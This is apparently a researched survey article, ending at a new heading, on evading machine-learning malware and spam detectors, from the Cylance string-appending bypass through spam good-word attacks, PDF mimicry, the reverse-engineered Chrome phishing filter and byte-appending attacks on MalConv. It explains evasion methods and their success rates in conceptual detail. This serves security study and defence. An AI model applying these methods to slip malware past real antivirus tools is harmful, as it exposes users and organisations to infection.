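# Universal bypasses of machine-learning antivirus engines

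## How a learned antivirus engine scores a file

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, showed that adding text strings from a video game to the end of malicious files made Cylance's antivirus engine rate most of the files harmless. The same strings worked on all ten of the top malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

A universal bypass is one fixed alteration that gets most malicious files past a given detector. Cylance's engine relied on machine learning: its designers trained a model on files already labelled malicious or harmless, instead of writing down what a malicious program looks like. The training determined how much each property of a file counted towards the verdict.

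### From signatures to learned classifiers

Older antivirus software works mainly by signature. Analysts extract a pattern that identifies a malicious program, such as a fingerprint of the whole file or the address of a server it contacts, and add it to a database that the scanner checks each new file against. The scanner can therefore catch only malware that somebody has already collected and confirmed, which Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, regard as its fatal drawback. They cite a count by the antivirus company Kaspersky of 360,000 malicious files a day on average in 2020. An expert often needs around ten hours to characterise a single malicious file, according to Raff and Nicholas (2020) in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*. They also cite a study of 100 million machines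 in which 94% of applications were unique to one machine, so a widely sold product constantly has to scan files that nobody has seen before.

Machine learning appealed to vendors because a trained model gives an answer for any file, including a new one. *Bot vs. Bot* (Anderson, 2017) compares a hand-written rule with a learned model using two measurements, a file's size and the number of times it contains a certain reference to the Windows settings database. The rule flags files below a certain size with more than three such references, so its boundary consists of two straight lines. A model trained on the same measurements can learn whatever boundary separates the malicious examples from the harmless ones.

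Antivirus products still use signatures. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe the roughly 70 products behind VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines at once, as a mixture of signatures, hand-made heuristics and machine learning. A file that fools a product's machine-learning model may therefore still be caught by its signatures or heuristics.

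The learned part is usually a static detector, which judges a file from its contents without running it. A dynamic detector runs the file in an isolated environment and watches its behaviour, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. Static detection is fast and safe, needs few resources, and when it succeeds, stops malware before it runs. However, a malicious author can hide a file's contents, most commonly by packing, which stores the original program in compressed or encrypted form inside a new one that unpacks it at run time. Dynamic detection avoids much of this problem because the malware has to act eventually, but it takes more time and equipment. Raff and Nicholas also describe malware that detects the test environment and hides its malicious behaviour until it is running elsewhere.

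### From a file to a verdict

A Windows program file begins with headers that tell the operating system how to load it. Sections containing the code and data follow. Some files also have extra bytes at the end, which Windows does not load into memory.

A learned classifier cannot take this structure in directly, because it works on a fixed-length list of numbers. The numbers are the file's features, and the best-documented public recipe for computing them is EMBER, which Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, released together with data on 1.1 million files. Their code measures eight groups of properties:

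- general facts such as the file's size
- the header fields
- the outside functions that the program imports
- the functions it exports to other programs
- the size and randomness of each section
- a count of every byte value
- a joint count of byte values and local randomness
- statistics on readable text, such as the number of strings and their average length

Some of a file's features are open-ended lists. A program can import any function, so a hash function assigns each imported function's name to one of 1,024 slots, and the model receives the filled slots. Every file is represented as a vector of 2,351 numbers.

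Anderson and Roth trained 100 small decision trees on these vectors. Each tree applies a short series of tests to the features and contributes a little to a total, which is converted to a score between 0 and 1. The model flags files that score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.871, it flagged just under 93% of the malicious files in the test set and fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones. Allowing up to 1% false alarms raised detection above 98.2%. A neural network that read the raw bytes instead of features chosen by people did slightly worse on the same files.

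These figures somewhat overstate how well the detector works. Anderson and Roth kept a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and as harmless only if none had, so they call the dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues later built a harder test from 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. Their own model, whose feature list has grown to 2,568 numbers, caught 94.48% of ordinary malware at a 1% false alarm rate but performed badly on this set. Researchers still use the older versions as targets. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) works with a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data.

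The threshold sits where it does because each false alarm interrupts somebody's work and sends support staff after a threat that does not exist. Harmless files also vastly outnumber malicious ones. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of about 80 to 1 on a network. At that ratio, EMBER's numbers give 0.8 false alerts for every 0.98 true ones when the false-alarm rate is 1%, so nearly half of all alerts are wrong. At a rate of 0.1%, about 8% are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say that the desired rate for deployed products is 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001% or less.

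When the threshold is set to allow very few false alarms, a good deal of malware gets through without any attack. On a Sophos dataset of 20 million files, Nguyen and colleagues raised detection at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 from an expected 69% to 80%. They also found that earlier studies had often chosen the threshold by looking at the test files, which vendors cannot do with future files. The resulting detection rates could be off by 35% or more in relative terms. The useful measure for attacks is the evasion rate, the share of previously detected malicious files that pass after modification, because it leaves out files the detector would have missed anyway.

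A strict threshold also makes evasion easier, because a malicious file only has to score below it and can do so without looking benign. Against the EMBER model, a score of 0.85 is low enough.

### What an attacker can change

Most early research on fooling classifiers concerned images. An altered image must still look like the original to a person, so researchers usually limit the total distance between the two and search within that limit. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) explain why this limit means little for malware. The victim never looks at a program's bytes, and the program does the same damage with a megabyte of irrelevant data attached.

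An attacker can easily add material to a file without affecting what the program does, such as bytes at the end that Windows never loads or an extra section that no instruction refers to. A static detector may still read all of it. Gimenez and colleagues observe that bloating a file in these ways can shift almost any static feature. Even features that look safe can change. Suspicious text may be hard to remove from a program, for example, but adding a lot of other text lowers any feature that measures the suspicious text as a proportion of the whole.

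An additive attack only adds content to a file. It appeals to attackers partly because removing content is much riskier. Deleting an imported function may break the program, and doing it properly can require the source code, which people who spread malware often do not have.

Malware still poses a difficulty that images do not, because the classifier sees numbers but the attacker has to produce a file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the working objects. A procedure $\varphi$ turns a program $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$. For an image, $\varphi$ is close to trivial, so a calculated change to the numbers directly changes the picture. For a program, $\varphi$ usually has no inverse, so an attacker may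 work out a change $\delta^*$ to the features that would make the file pass, yet find no program with exactly those features.

What the attacker can do is apply a series of edits $\mathbf{T}$ to the program and see where its features land:

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

The term $\eta$ stands for side effects. Adding a call to a harmless function, for example, also means adding its parameters and importing its dependencies. This alters features the attacker did not intend to change, which can raise or lower the score. A successful change in feature space is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack on real files, and a study that only modifies feature vectors has not shown that malware with those features exists.

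Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on attacks in the problem space. The first is available transformations, the edits the attacker can actually make, which for an additive attack means only additions. The second is preserved semantics, which requires the changed program to still do what the original did. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, they define this through a set of tests that both versions must pass in the same way. The third is plausibility, which means that an analyst who inspects the object should take it for a normal member of its kind. The fourth is robustness to preprocessing, which means that the attack must survive whatever is done to the file before it reaches the model. If the detector discards unloaded bytes first, an attack that depends on those bytes fails without any change to the model.

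Text copied from a game onto the end of a hacking tool meets the first two constraints fairly easily. It does poorly on plausibility because an analyst who opened the file would wonder why the text was there, but nobody has a reason to open a file that the engine has just rated harmless. Preprocessing is the constraint most likely to defeat it. To show that an attack could meet all four, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones. They evaded a well-known Android classifier and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app.

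### A score worked by hand

The simplest learned classifier adds up weights. Take an invented one that flags any file with a score above 0. It starts every file at a bias of −1.0, and a particular malicious file has three suspicious features with weights of +2.0, +1.5 and +1.0:

$$-1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.5$$

The detector flags the file. Suppose training also gave small negative weights to certain text strings because they turned up mostly in harmless programs, and that the attacker adds forty of them at −0.1 each:

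$$3.5 + 40 \times (-0.1) = -0.5$$

The file passes, even though all three suspicious features are still there and the program does exactly what it did before. The attacker did not need any single powerful string, because forty weak signs that the file was benign together outweighed three strong signs that it was malicious.

The designer could spread the weights more evenly so that no easily added feature counts for much. If each string carried only −0.01, the attacker would need 350 of them. The hardened Android classifier mentioned above uses this idea, which makes the attack harder but still possible. Alternatively, the designer could forbid negative weights, which gives a monotone classifier, one whose malware score can never fall when features increase. The forty strings would then no longer lower the score, but the detector would also lose whatever it had learned from signs that a file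 is harmless.

In a real engine that uses a neural network or a set of decision trees, the effect of a string can depend on what else the file contains, so adding the same string may lower one file's score by 4 points and barely change another's.

The difficulty of finding the forty strings depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model and can read the weights directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the detector returns. If it returns the score, the attacker can test each string alone and look for a drop of 0.1. If it returns only a verdict, nothing appears to change until the attacker has added thirty-five of them, which brings the score to 0. Ling and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether a detector that reveals its score still counts as a black box. An attacker can also have partial access, such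 as knowing the features but not the weights.

### Three senses of "universal"

The forty strings subtract 4.0 from the score of every file that does not already contain them. Any malicious file that scored between 0 and 4.0 now passes, and one that scored 5.0 is still caught. This is the universality across files that defines a universal bypass, and it is a matter of degree, because the evasion rate depends on how many malicious files score close enough to the threshold. Skylight Cyber used "universal" to mean that a treatment works on almost any malicious program. Cylance disputed the label, as the trade publication SC Media reported, and the company's internal tests found a success rate of 50%. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, gives the reported rate as roughly 85%.

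Universality across detectors, or transfer, means that a change built against one classifier also works on another. The way a classifier calculates its score doesn't guarantee this. A second vendor's model might give the same strings negative weights if it learned from similar harmless files, or it might ignore them. In its notice, the CERT Coordination Center said that the particular strings exploited a quirk of Cylance's model, but that the method of finding them would probably work on other security products that rely on machine learning.

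Universality over time means that the change still works after the vendor retrains or repairs the model. Pierazzi and colleagues warn attackers against relying on brittle features, because those are usually the first to change when a model improves. In the worked example, if the vendor learns of the forty strings and removes them from the model, the file's score returns to 3.5. But if the model holds another forty harmless strings with similar weights, the attacker can use those instead. After Cylance removed the features most open to tampering, the CERT Coordination Center judged that the remaining ones "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

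## Padding and mimicry against early learned filters, 2005 to 2016

By 2005, fourteen years before Skylight Cyber padded malware with text from a game, spammers were padding their messages with innocent words. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well this works. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces additive attacks on malware detectors to that paper, because many of these detectors also add up evidence, so harmless additions can offset signs of malware.

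### Finding words that lower the score

Lowd and Meek attacked two kinds of filter, both of which add up weights as in the worked example above. The first was naive Bayes, the most popular spam filter at the time. It sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate email:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i} \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

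Here $X_i$ is one feature of the message, usually the presence of a particular word. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate email as in spam contributes $\log(1/10)$, or about −2.3. The second kind, a maximum entropy filter, also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but training sets all the weights together to separate the two classes.

They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. They let each filter block 10% of legitimate email, a high rate chosen partly because users had mislabelled some messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to fool. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through, so their basic measurement already captured the effect of reusing one list on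 many messages.

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained random words that the average dictionary word counted as evidence of spam. Common English words helped, but for most sources of text the spammer needed more than 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words that are frequent in ordinary writing and rare in spam. About 112 of those were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. These figures slightly overstate the attack's effectiveness, because each depends on choosing the best source of words for that filter, which a guessing spammer could not identify. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, while posts from USENET discussion groups did the opposite.

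A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages, but learns only the verdict on each, and adding one word rarely changes it. Lowd and Meek therefore start from a legitimate message and change it one word at a time into a spam message until the verdict flips. The resulting message is barely spam, so adding a single good word will usually flip the verdict back, and the spammer can go through a dictionary testing one word at a time. A longer version of the search also finds the strongest good words by adding a spammy word to the message and checking which good words still outweigh it.

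| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| Testing until enough good words turn up | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Searching for the strongest words | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

Whether nine words justify sending 69,000 test messages depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

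The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter but was much easier to beat with test messages. Adding its single strongest good word moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold. When the filter was trained to prefer smaller weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

The spam filter POPFile had an even simpler weakness. It counted every repeat of a word in a message, while filters such as SpamBayes ignored repeats. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how a spammer could exploit this by repeating one word that the filter associated with legitimate mail.

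### What retraining did

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. To test it, they mounted a heavier attack, adding random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it passed the filter or they had added 100. With the list from the quicker search, the naive Bayes filter blocked 62.5% less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter 99.8% less. With the strongest words, the reductions were 87.2% and 99.9%. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 more messages, with the spam padded in the same way, and gave those messages extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and sometimes slightly more.

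This result favors the defender, but it applies only to a spammer who keeps using the old word list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

Retraining also gives spammers a way to tamper with the filter, since their messages become training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes useless. Training on spam full of ordinary words makes the filter treat them as suspicious, so it starts to block legitimate email. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed remedy that treats common words as neutral because an attacker can easily guess them.

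### Mimicry against PDF detectors

An attacker who edits a malicious PDF has to keep it working, which is not a concern when adding words to an email. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online research service that ran each PDF through 1,000 decision trees and reported the percentage that classified it as malicious. PDFrate's designers had described 135 of its 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and one of its training sets was public.

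PDFrate searched the raw bytes of a file from beginning to end for certain patterns. PDF readers, by contrast, start at the end of the file, find an index there and go straight to the objects it lists. Šrndić and Laskov put their additions in a part of the file that PDFrate searched but PDF readers skip. This let them set 35 features freely and increase 33 others, together about a third of PDFrate's features.

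The attack had visible side effects, which Pierazzi and colleagues later wrote as $\eta$. In one file it called for an author's name with a length of 0, but also for two lower-case letters, three digits and six other characters, so the name came out 11 characters long. Šrndić and Laskov made the edits one by one, without trying to work out all such dependencies, and relied on the file ending up close enough to the target.

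They chose the target feature values in two ways. The first, a mimicry attack, copied as many values as possible from a harmless file. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against a detector they had trained themselves. The second, gradient descent, repeatedly shifted the features in the direction that lowered a substitute model's score fastest, while also moving them towards values common in real harmless files.

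They tested both on 100 malicious files that PDFrate had been trained on, 97 of which it scored at 100%. An attacker who knew only the features, and had to collect other files to train a substitute model, lowered the median score to about 33% with gradient descent. An attacker who also had the original training data and knew the type of model lowered it to 28% with mimicry, so the extra knowledge helped surprisingly little. The first attack worked even though its substitute model classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude in their survey, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, that knowing the detector's features is critical to attacks that transfer.

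Each file got its own set of changes, so these were not universal bypasses. Gradient descent altered the same 45 features in almost every file, which suggests that one set of changes might work on many files, but Šrndić and Laskov did not try a single fixed set on all 100.

They also tested a defence proposed by PDFrate's designers, altering some of the malicious training files as an attacker would. It worked when the defender had guessed the attack correctly. A model prepared for a different attack detected fewer than 10% of the mimicry files, but training on mimicry examples restored detection. Like Lowd and Meek's retraining, this defence is limited because it needs examples of the attack.

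### Change sequences that worked on many files

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) measured reuse directly in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. They attacked a local copy of PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost, which examines a PDF's structure. Each of Hidost's 6,087 features records whether a particular path exists in the file's tree of objects. Hidost's designers had reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive raised missed files from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000.

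Xu and colleagues used a genetic search that makes 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, taking the new ones from three harmless PDFs. The program opens each variant in an isolated machine to check that the malware still contacts the same addresses, and gets a score for it from the detector. It discards variants that no longer work, makes further changes to the best ones, and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. The attacker needs the score, but no knowledge of the model.

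Against each detector, the search found a working variant of each of the 500 files that passed. On one desktop computer, it took just under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. Adding features was enough for 761 of the 2,859 variants that got past Hidost. One file's PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after the search inserted several ordinary pages. The change in the number of fonts mattered most. Malware authors rarely include any text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious.

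To save time, the program stored each successful sequence of changes and tried it on later files. Xu and colleagues afterwards replayed every stored sequence on all 500 files. Inserting a single page from a harmless document got 155 of them past PDFrate, and 15 sequences together got 400 past it. Against Hidost, one sequence of 61 changes worked on 334 files, or 67%. That is a universal bypass in the sense used here, three years before the Cylance bypass, although the figure comes from the same files used in the search. A more varied collection might well have given a lower figure, since all 500 files exploited one of two flaws in Adobe's PDF reader.

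The variants made to fool Hidost also fooled PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but those made to fool PDFrate fooled Hidost for only two. Rearranging a document's structure also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, whereas changing those counts has little effect on the paths that Hidost checks.

### When every customer has the model

Xu and colleagues needed a detector that they could query thousands of times. Attackers could examine the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser directly, because the whole model ran on the user's computer. In 2016 Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*. The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules, each of which multiplied a weight by the values of up to four features, such as a phrase on the page or a part of its address. The browser added up the results and converted the total to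 a score between 0 and 1. Chrome treated pages that scored below 0.5 as legitimate and sent nothing about them to Google's servers for further checking.

Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their hashes, codes that nobody can feasibly reverse. But an attacker can still guess an input, hash it and check for a match. Liang and colleagues did this with large collections of web addresses and text and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, enough to read 84.8% of the rules completely.

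They then took 100 recent phishing pages and added features that carried negative weights. All 100 passed in the then-current version of Chrome. Using only features of the page's structure, they needed between one and six per page, and 2.2 on average. The filter's score for a copy of a Chase Bank login page fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784 after they added six phrases. The filter adds up weights in log odds, and on that scale the score fell by about 7.5, or 1.25 per phrase. They picked from the same ranked list of negative-weight features for every page. Since a rule with one feature subtracts the same amount wherever it applies, adding the top six to every page would presumably have worked on nearly all of them, but they report how many each page needed rather than testing a fixed set.

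According to Liang and colleagues, Google's developers believed that attacks on the company's separate, server-side phishing classifier would be limited or expensive, because a phisher could not make a page look legitimate to the classifier while keeping it useful and similar to the site it imitated. A phisher who has the model can get around this fairly easily by adding text in the same colour as the background.

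Confidence in machine learning was common enough among security vendors for competitors to make fun of it. *Defeating Machine Learning*, a talk by Klein and Peters at the Black Hat security conference in 2015, included a slide that listed the technology's advantage as "Unstoppable" and its drawbacks as "None". Klein and Peters were data scientists at BluVector, itself a security vendor, so the slide is a parody by competitors and not a record of what any company promised.

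Klein and Peters pointed out that vendors ship the same model to every customer, just as they used to ship the same signatures. An attacker can obtain a copy and test files against it in private, knowing that every customer still has the same model. Klein and Peters assumed that the attacker could not see inside the software. In their demonstration, the attacker repeatedly re-encoded a malicious program and tested it. A bypass found this way may work for only one malicious file, but that file gets past every customer's copy.

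Klein and Peters proposed that each customer should retrain the model on some local files. They started with a model trained on 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious files and made ten versions, each trained on an additional 1,000 harmless local files. Average accuracy barely changed, with 3.2% of malware missed against 3.3% for the original, and any two of the new versions shared only about 46% of their mistakes. Those mistakes include false alarms and were made on ordinary test files, so the figure does not measure how often a deliberate bypass of one version would work on another. Few vendors had tried anything similar, which Klein and Peters attributed to logistics, cost and perceived risk.

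## Attacks on networks that read raw bytes, 2017 to 2019

The spam, PDF and phishing filters of the previous decade measured features that people had chosen, and attackers beat them by changing those features. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that instead reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and learns during training which patterns indicate malware. By January 2019 four teams had published attacks on MalConv.

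Raff and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-made features because they take expert effort to design and maintain, and malware authors keep adapting to them. Even extracting the features can be hard, since malware files often don't follow the official format. Neural networks already worked directly on raw images, sound and text.

They also wrote that MalConv "would require considerably more work to circumvent" than an earlier method that needed no expert features. That method looked for exact short byte sequences, so changing a single byte could make a feature disappear.

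### How MalConv scores a file

MalConv processes a file in four steps:

1. **Embedding.** The network replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training. A byte's own value is a poor input, because byte 101 is not necessarily more like byte 100 than like byte 7. The network reads only the first 2 MB of a file and fills up shorter files with a special padding symbol.
2. **Gated convolution.** It cuts the file into windows of 500 bytes, at most 4,195 of them, and applies the same 128 pattern detectors, called filters, to every window. Each filter produces a response and a second number between 0 and 1, the gate, which scales the response down.
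3. **Global max pooling.** For each filter, the network keeps the highest response found anywhere in the file and discards all the others.
4. **Scoring.** The final layers combine the 128 remaining numbers into a probability that the file is malicious. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as malware.

The second and third steps amount to

$$m_k = \max_{w}\; a_k(w)\,\sigma(b_k(w)), \qquad k = 1,\dots,128$$

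where $w$ runs over the windows, $a_k(w)$ is the response of filter $k$, and $\sigma(b_k(w))$ is its gate. The final layers see only the maxima $m_1,\dots,m_{128}$.

Max pooling suits program files because their parts can appear in almost any order, so a pattern should count wherever it occurs. Raff and colleagues also tried averaging the responses, which worked less well. Averaging would dilute a sign of malware that occurs only once in a file.

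MalConv classified 88.1% and 89.6% of files correctly on two test collections after training on 400,000 files, with harmless and malicious files given equal weight. Training on two million files took a month on eight graphics processors and raised the figures to 94.0% and 90.9%. These results were promising in 2017 for a network that read raw bytes without expert-designed features, but a year later MalConv performed slightly worse than EMBER's decision trees.

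### Why added bytes can lower the score

Adding a window to the end of a file leaves the existing windows almost entirely unchanged, so it cannot lower any filter's maximum, including maxima produced by the malicious code. But the attacker can raise the maxima of filters that count towards a harmless verdict.

In a hypothetical example, a filter responds to something common in harmless programs, and the final layers subtract 3 points from a file's score for each unit of the filter's maximum response. If the maximum in a malicious file is 0.3, the filter lowers the score by 0.9. Adding a window with a response of 1.5 raises the total reduction to 4.5, a further drop of 3.6 points. In a file whose maximum is already 1.0, the same window lowers the score by only 1.5 more points.

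A 500-byte window has too many possible contents to try them all. An attacker with white-box access can instead use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each input number changed slightly. Bytes are discrete, so the attacker computes the gradient for the eight numbers in each byte's embedding. The attacker uses it to find the direction that would lower the score fastest, then picks the real byte whose embedding lies closest to that direction. Repeating this for all the added bytes gradually builds a block that the network associates with harmless files.

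Šrndić and Laskov had used gradients in a similar way against PDFrate, but some of the feature values they calculated could not occur together in a real PDF. An attacker who adds bytes after the end of a program has much more freedom, because those bytes can take any value.

### The first attacks

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files. When they chose the bytes by gradient, 60% of the files evaded detection, although the additions made up less than 1% of the network's input. Random bytes had little effect. The chosen bytes were mostly a few values repeated many times, in a pattern specific to each file.

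Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked a network they had trained themselves on about 6,600 files, compared with the 400,000 used by Raff and colleagues. It caught about 85% of malware on average, but this varied widely between three random splits of the data. They acknowledge that the small training set, and an input limit of one million bytes instead of two million, may have made evasion easier. On the other hand, they attacked the end of the file, where the gradient was much smaller than near the beginning. Changes near the beginning would probably have lowered the score more.

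Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, reported evasion rates of about 99% with fewer than 1,000 added bytes. They placed these bytes either at the end of the file or in unused space inside it. The added bytes only had to fill one whole window, and allowing up to 2,500 did not help. This is consistent with max pooling, since a single window can set the maximum of every filter the attacker needs. They also found that the programs behaved identically before and after the change.

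### One payload in many files

Kreuk and colleagues then tested whether payloads could be reused, on 223 malicious files from five malware families that the network had not seen in training. When they moved each payload from the end of its file to the middle, every file still evaded detection. When they put a payload made for one file into another, 75% evaded detection.

The first result follows almost directly from the architecture, because a filter responds to a window in the same way wherever the window sits, if the payload lines up with the window boundaries. The 75% figure is more informative, because each file has its own maxima and starting score, which determine how far a given payload lowers the score and whether the drop is enough to evade detection.

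Kreuk and colleagues moved payloads between files but did not report how one fixed payload did on all 223, so their result does not quite measure a universal bypass. If they paired the files at random, the average payload would have worked on about 75% of them, and the best one on at least that share. That would be comparable to the 67% that Xu and colleagues achieved against Hidost with one sequence of edits.

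The training data are another reason for doubt. Kreuk and colleagues took their harmless files from a fresh installation of Windows and software from more than 50 vendors. Their malicious files came from a 2015 Microsoft competition, and the published versions had no headers. The network could therefore have reached its 97% test accuracy largely by checking whether a file had a header, which ordinary harmless programs always have.

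The malware used in the attacks did have headers, so the network may already have been biased towards classifying it as harmless. Kreuk and colleagues do not report how many of the 223 files it flagged before they added anything. Raff and colleagues had also warned against taking harmless examples from a clean Windows installation, because a model trained on them learns to recognise Microsoft software rather than harmless software. The 75% result therefore shows that one payload could work on many files against this network, but the rate may well be lower against a better-trained one.

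### Larger training sets

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, trained MalConv on 12.5 million files, including data from the security company FireEye, where Coull and Johns worked. They compared this network with the public copy trained on EMBER and with a third network, which they trained on only 8,598 files to imitate the conditions of Kolosnjaji and colleagues. On the same large test set, the network trained on the most data was 89% accurate and the one trained on the least was 73%.

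They attacked each network with 400 malicious files that it had correctly flagged. To save time, their main attack calculated the gradient only once and changed all the added bytes together. The table gives the evasion rates with 10,000 added bytes.

| Added bytes | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on EMBER | Trained on 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied from the start of harmless files | 9% | 2% | 1% |
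| Chosen with one gradient calculation | 1% | 33% | 71% |

Training on more data made the network easier to fool with the gradient, and the smallest training set produced the most resistant network. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more files learns more about sequences of bytes, so a single gradient is a better guide to changing many bytes at once. The comparison with EMBER doesn't isolate the effect of data size, because the public copy of the network also reads only 1 MB of each file.

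Copying harmless content is the most similar of the three attacks to the Cylance bypass, and it hardly worked on the better-trained networks. However, Suciu and colleagues copied the opening bytes of harmless files without testing which content lowered the score most.

They also rebuilt the attack of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, which recalculates the gradient many times, but no file evaded detection. Some of the bytes kept cycling through the same values. Kolosnjaji and colleagues had padded short files with ordinary zero bytes instead of MalConv's special symbol. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, found the attack quite effective against the EMBER copy of MalConv, which does use the special symbol. Their team included Biggio and Roli, who had worked on the original attack, and Coull, who had worked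 on the failed replication, so the failure may have come from details of the implementation.

#### Appending against filling gaps

Windows programs often contain gaps between sections because each section must start at a multiple of a fixed block size. Suciu and colleagues compared adding bytes at the end of a file with overwriting these gaps. Overwriting the gaps got at most 15% of files past the EMBER network and 28% past the network trained on 12.5 million files.

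Changing bytes in the gaps worked better than appending the same number. On the larger network, about 1,000 changed bytes gave an evasion rate of 27% in the gaps and around 20% when appended. A changed byte in a gap shares its window with existing content, so the attacker can build on the response that content already produces instead of having to fill a whole window. But the files had only about 2,000 bytes of gap space on average, while an attacker can append many more. Appending is also limited, since 13% of a sample of 200 malicious files already exceeded the 2 MB that MalConv reads.

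#### Reuse on a different network

Suciu and colleagues took the files that had fooled the EMBER network and tried them on the network trained on 12.5 million files, and vice versa. At most two of 400 fooled the other network, even though the two shared a design and differed mainly in their training. This result applies to changes made with a single gradient calculation, and they left stronger attacks for later work.

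They did not test one payload on several files, so Kreuk and colleagues' 75% result remained unconfirmed on a network trained at this scale. There is still some reason to expect a similar effect, because Suciu and colleagues attribute the success of appended bytes to MalConv's insensitivity to position, which also lets a payload work in a new place.

### What the network had learned from headers

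Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, examined which bytes MalConv based its verdicts on. They used a method called integrated gradients, which compares a file $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$ and credits each input number with part of the difference in score:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

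Here $f$ is the network's score, and the integral adds up the gradient for input $i$ along a straight line from the baseline to the file. The credits for all the inputs sum to the difference between the file's score and the baseline's. They chose an empty file as the baseline rather than a file full of zeros, because MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20% probability of being malware.

MalConv gave more weight to the headers than to the section containing the program's code. It even gave weight to the DOS header, a leftover from older Microsoft systems. Modern Windows uses only two values in that header. Some of the header's bytes counted towards malware and others against it, although they are much the same in every Windows program. Demetrio and colleagues conclude that MalConv may have learned an accidental difference between the headers of malicious and harmless files in its training data.

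To show the consequence, they used gradients to change only the unused bytes of the DOS header, and 52 of 60 malicious programs evaded detection. This evasion attack is not additive, because it overwrites existing bytes. A defender could easily defeat it by replacing the DOS header with a standard one before scoring the file, the kind of preprocessing that Pierazzi and colleagues later told attackers to expect.

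Raff and colleagues had already found that 58% to 61% of the regions that influenced MalConv's verdicts lay in the main program header. They considered this an improvement, because the older method based on exact byte sequences had drawn almost all its information from the header.

### Deeper and later networks

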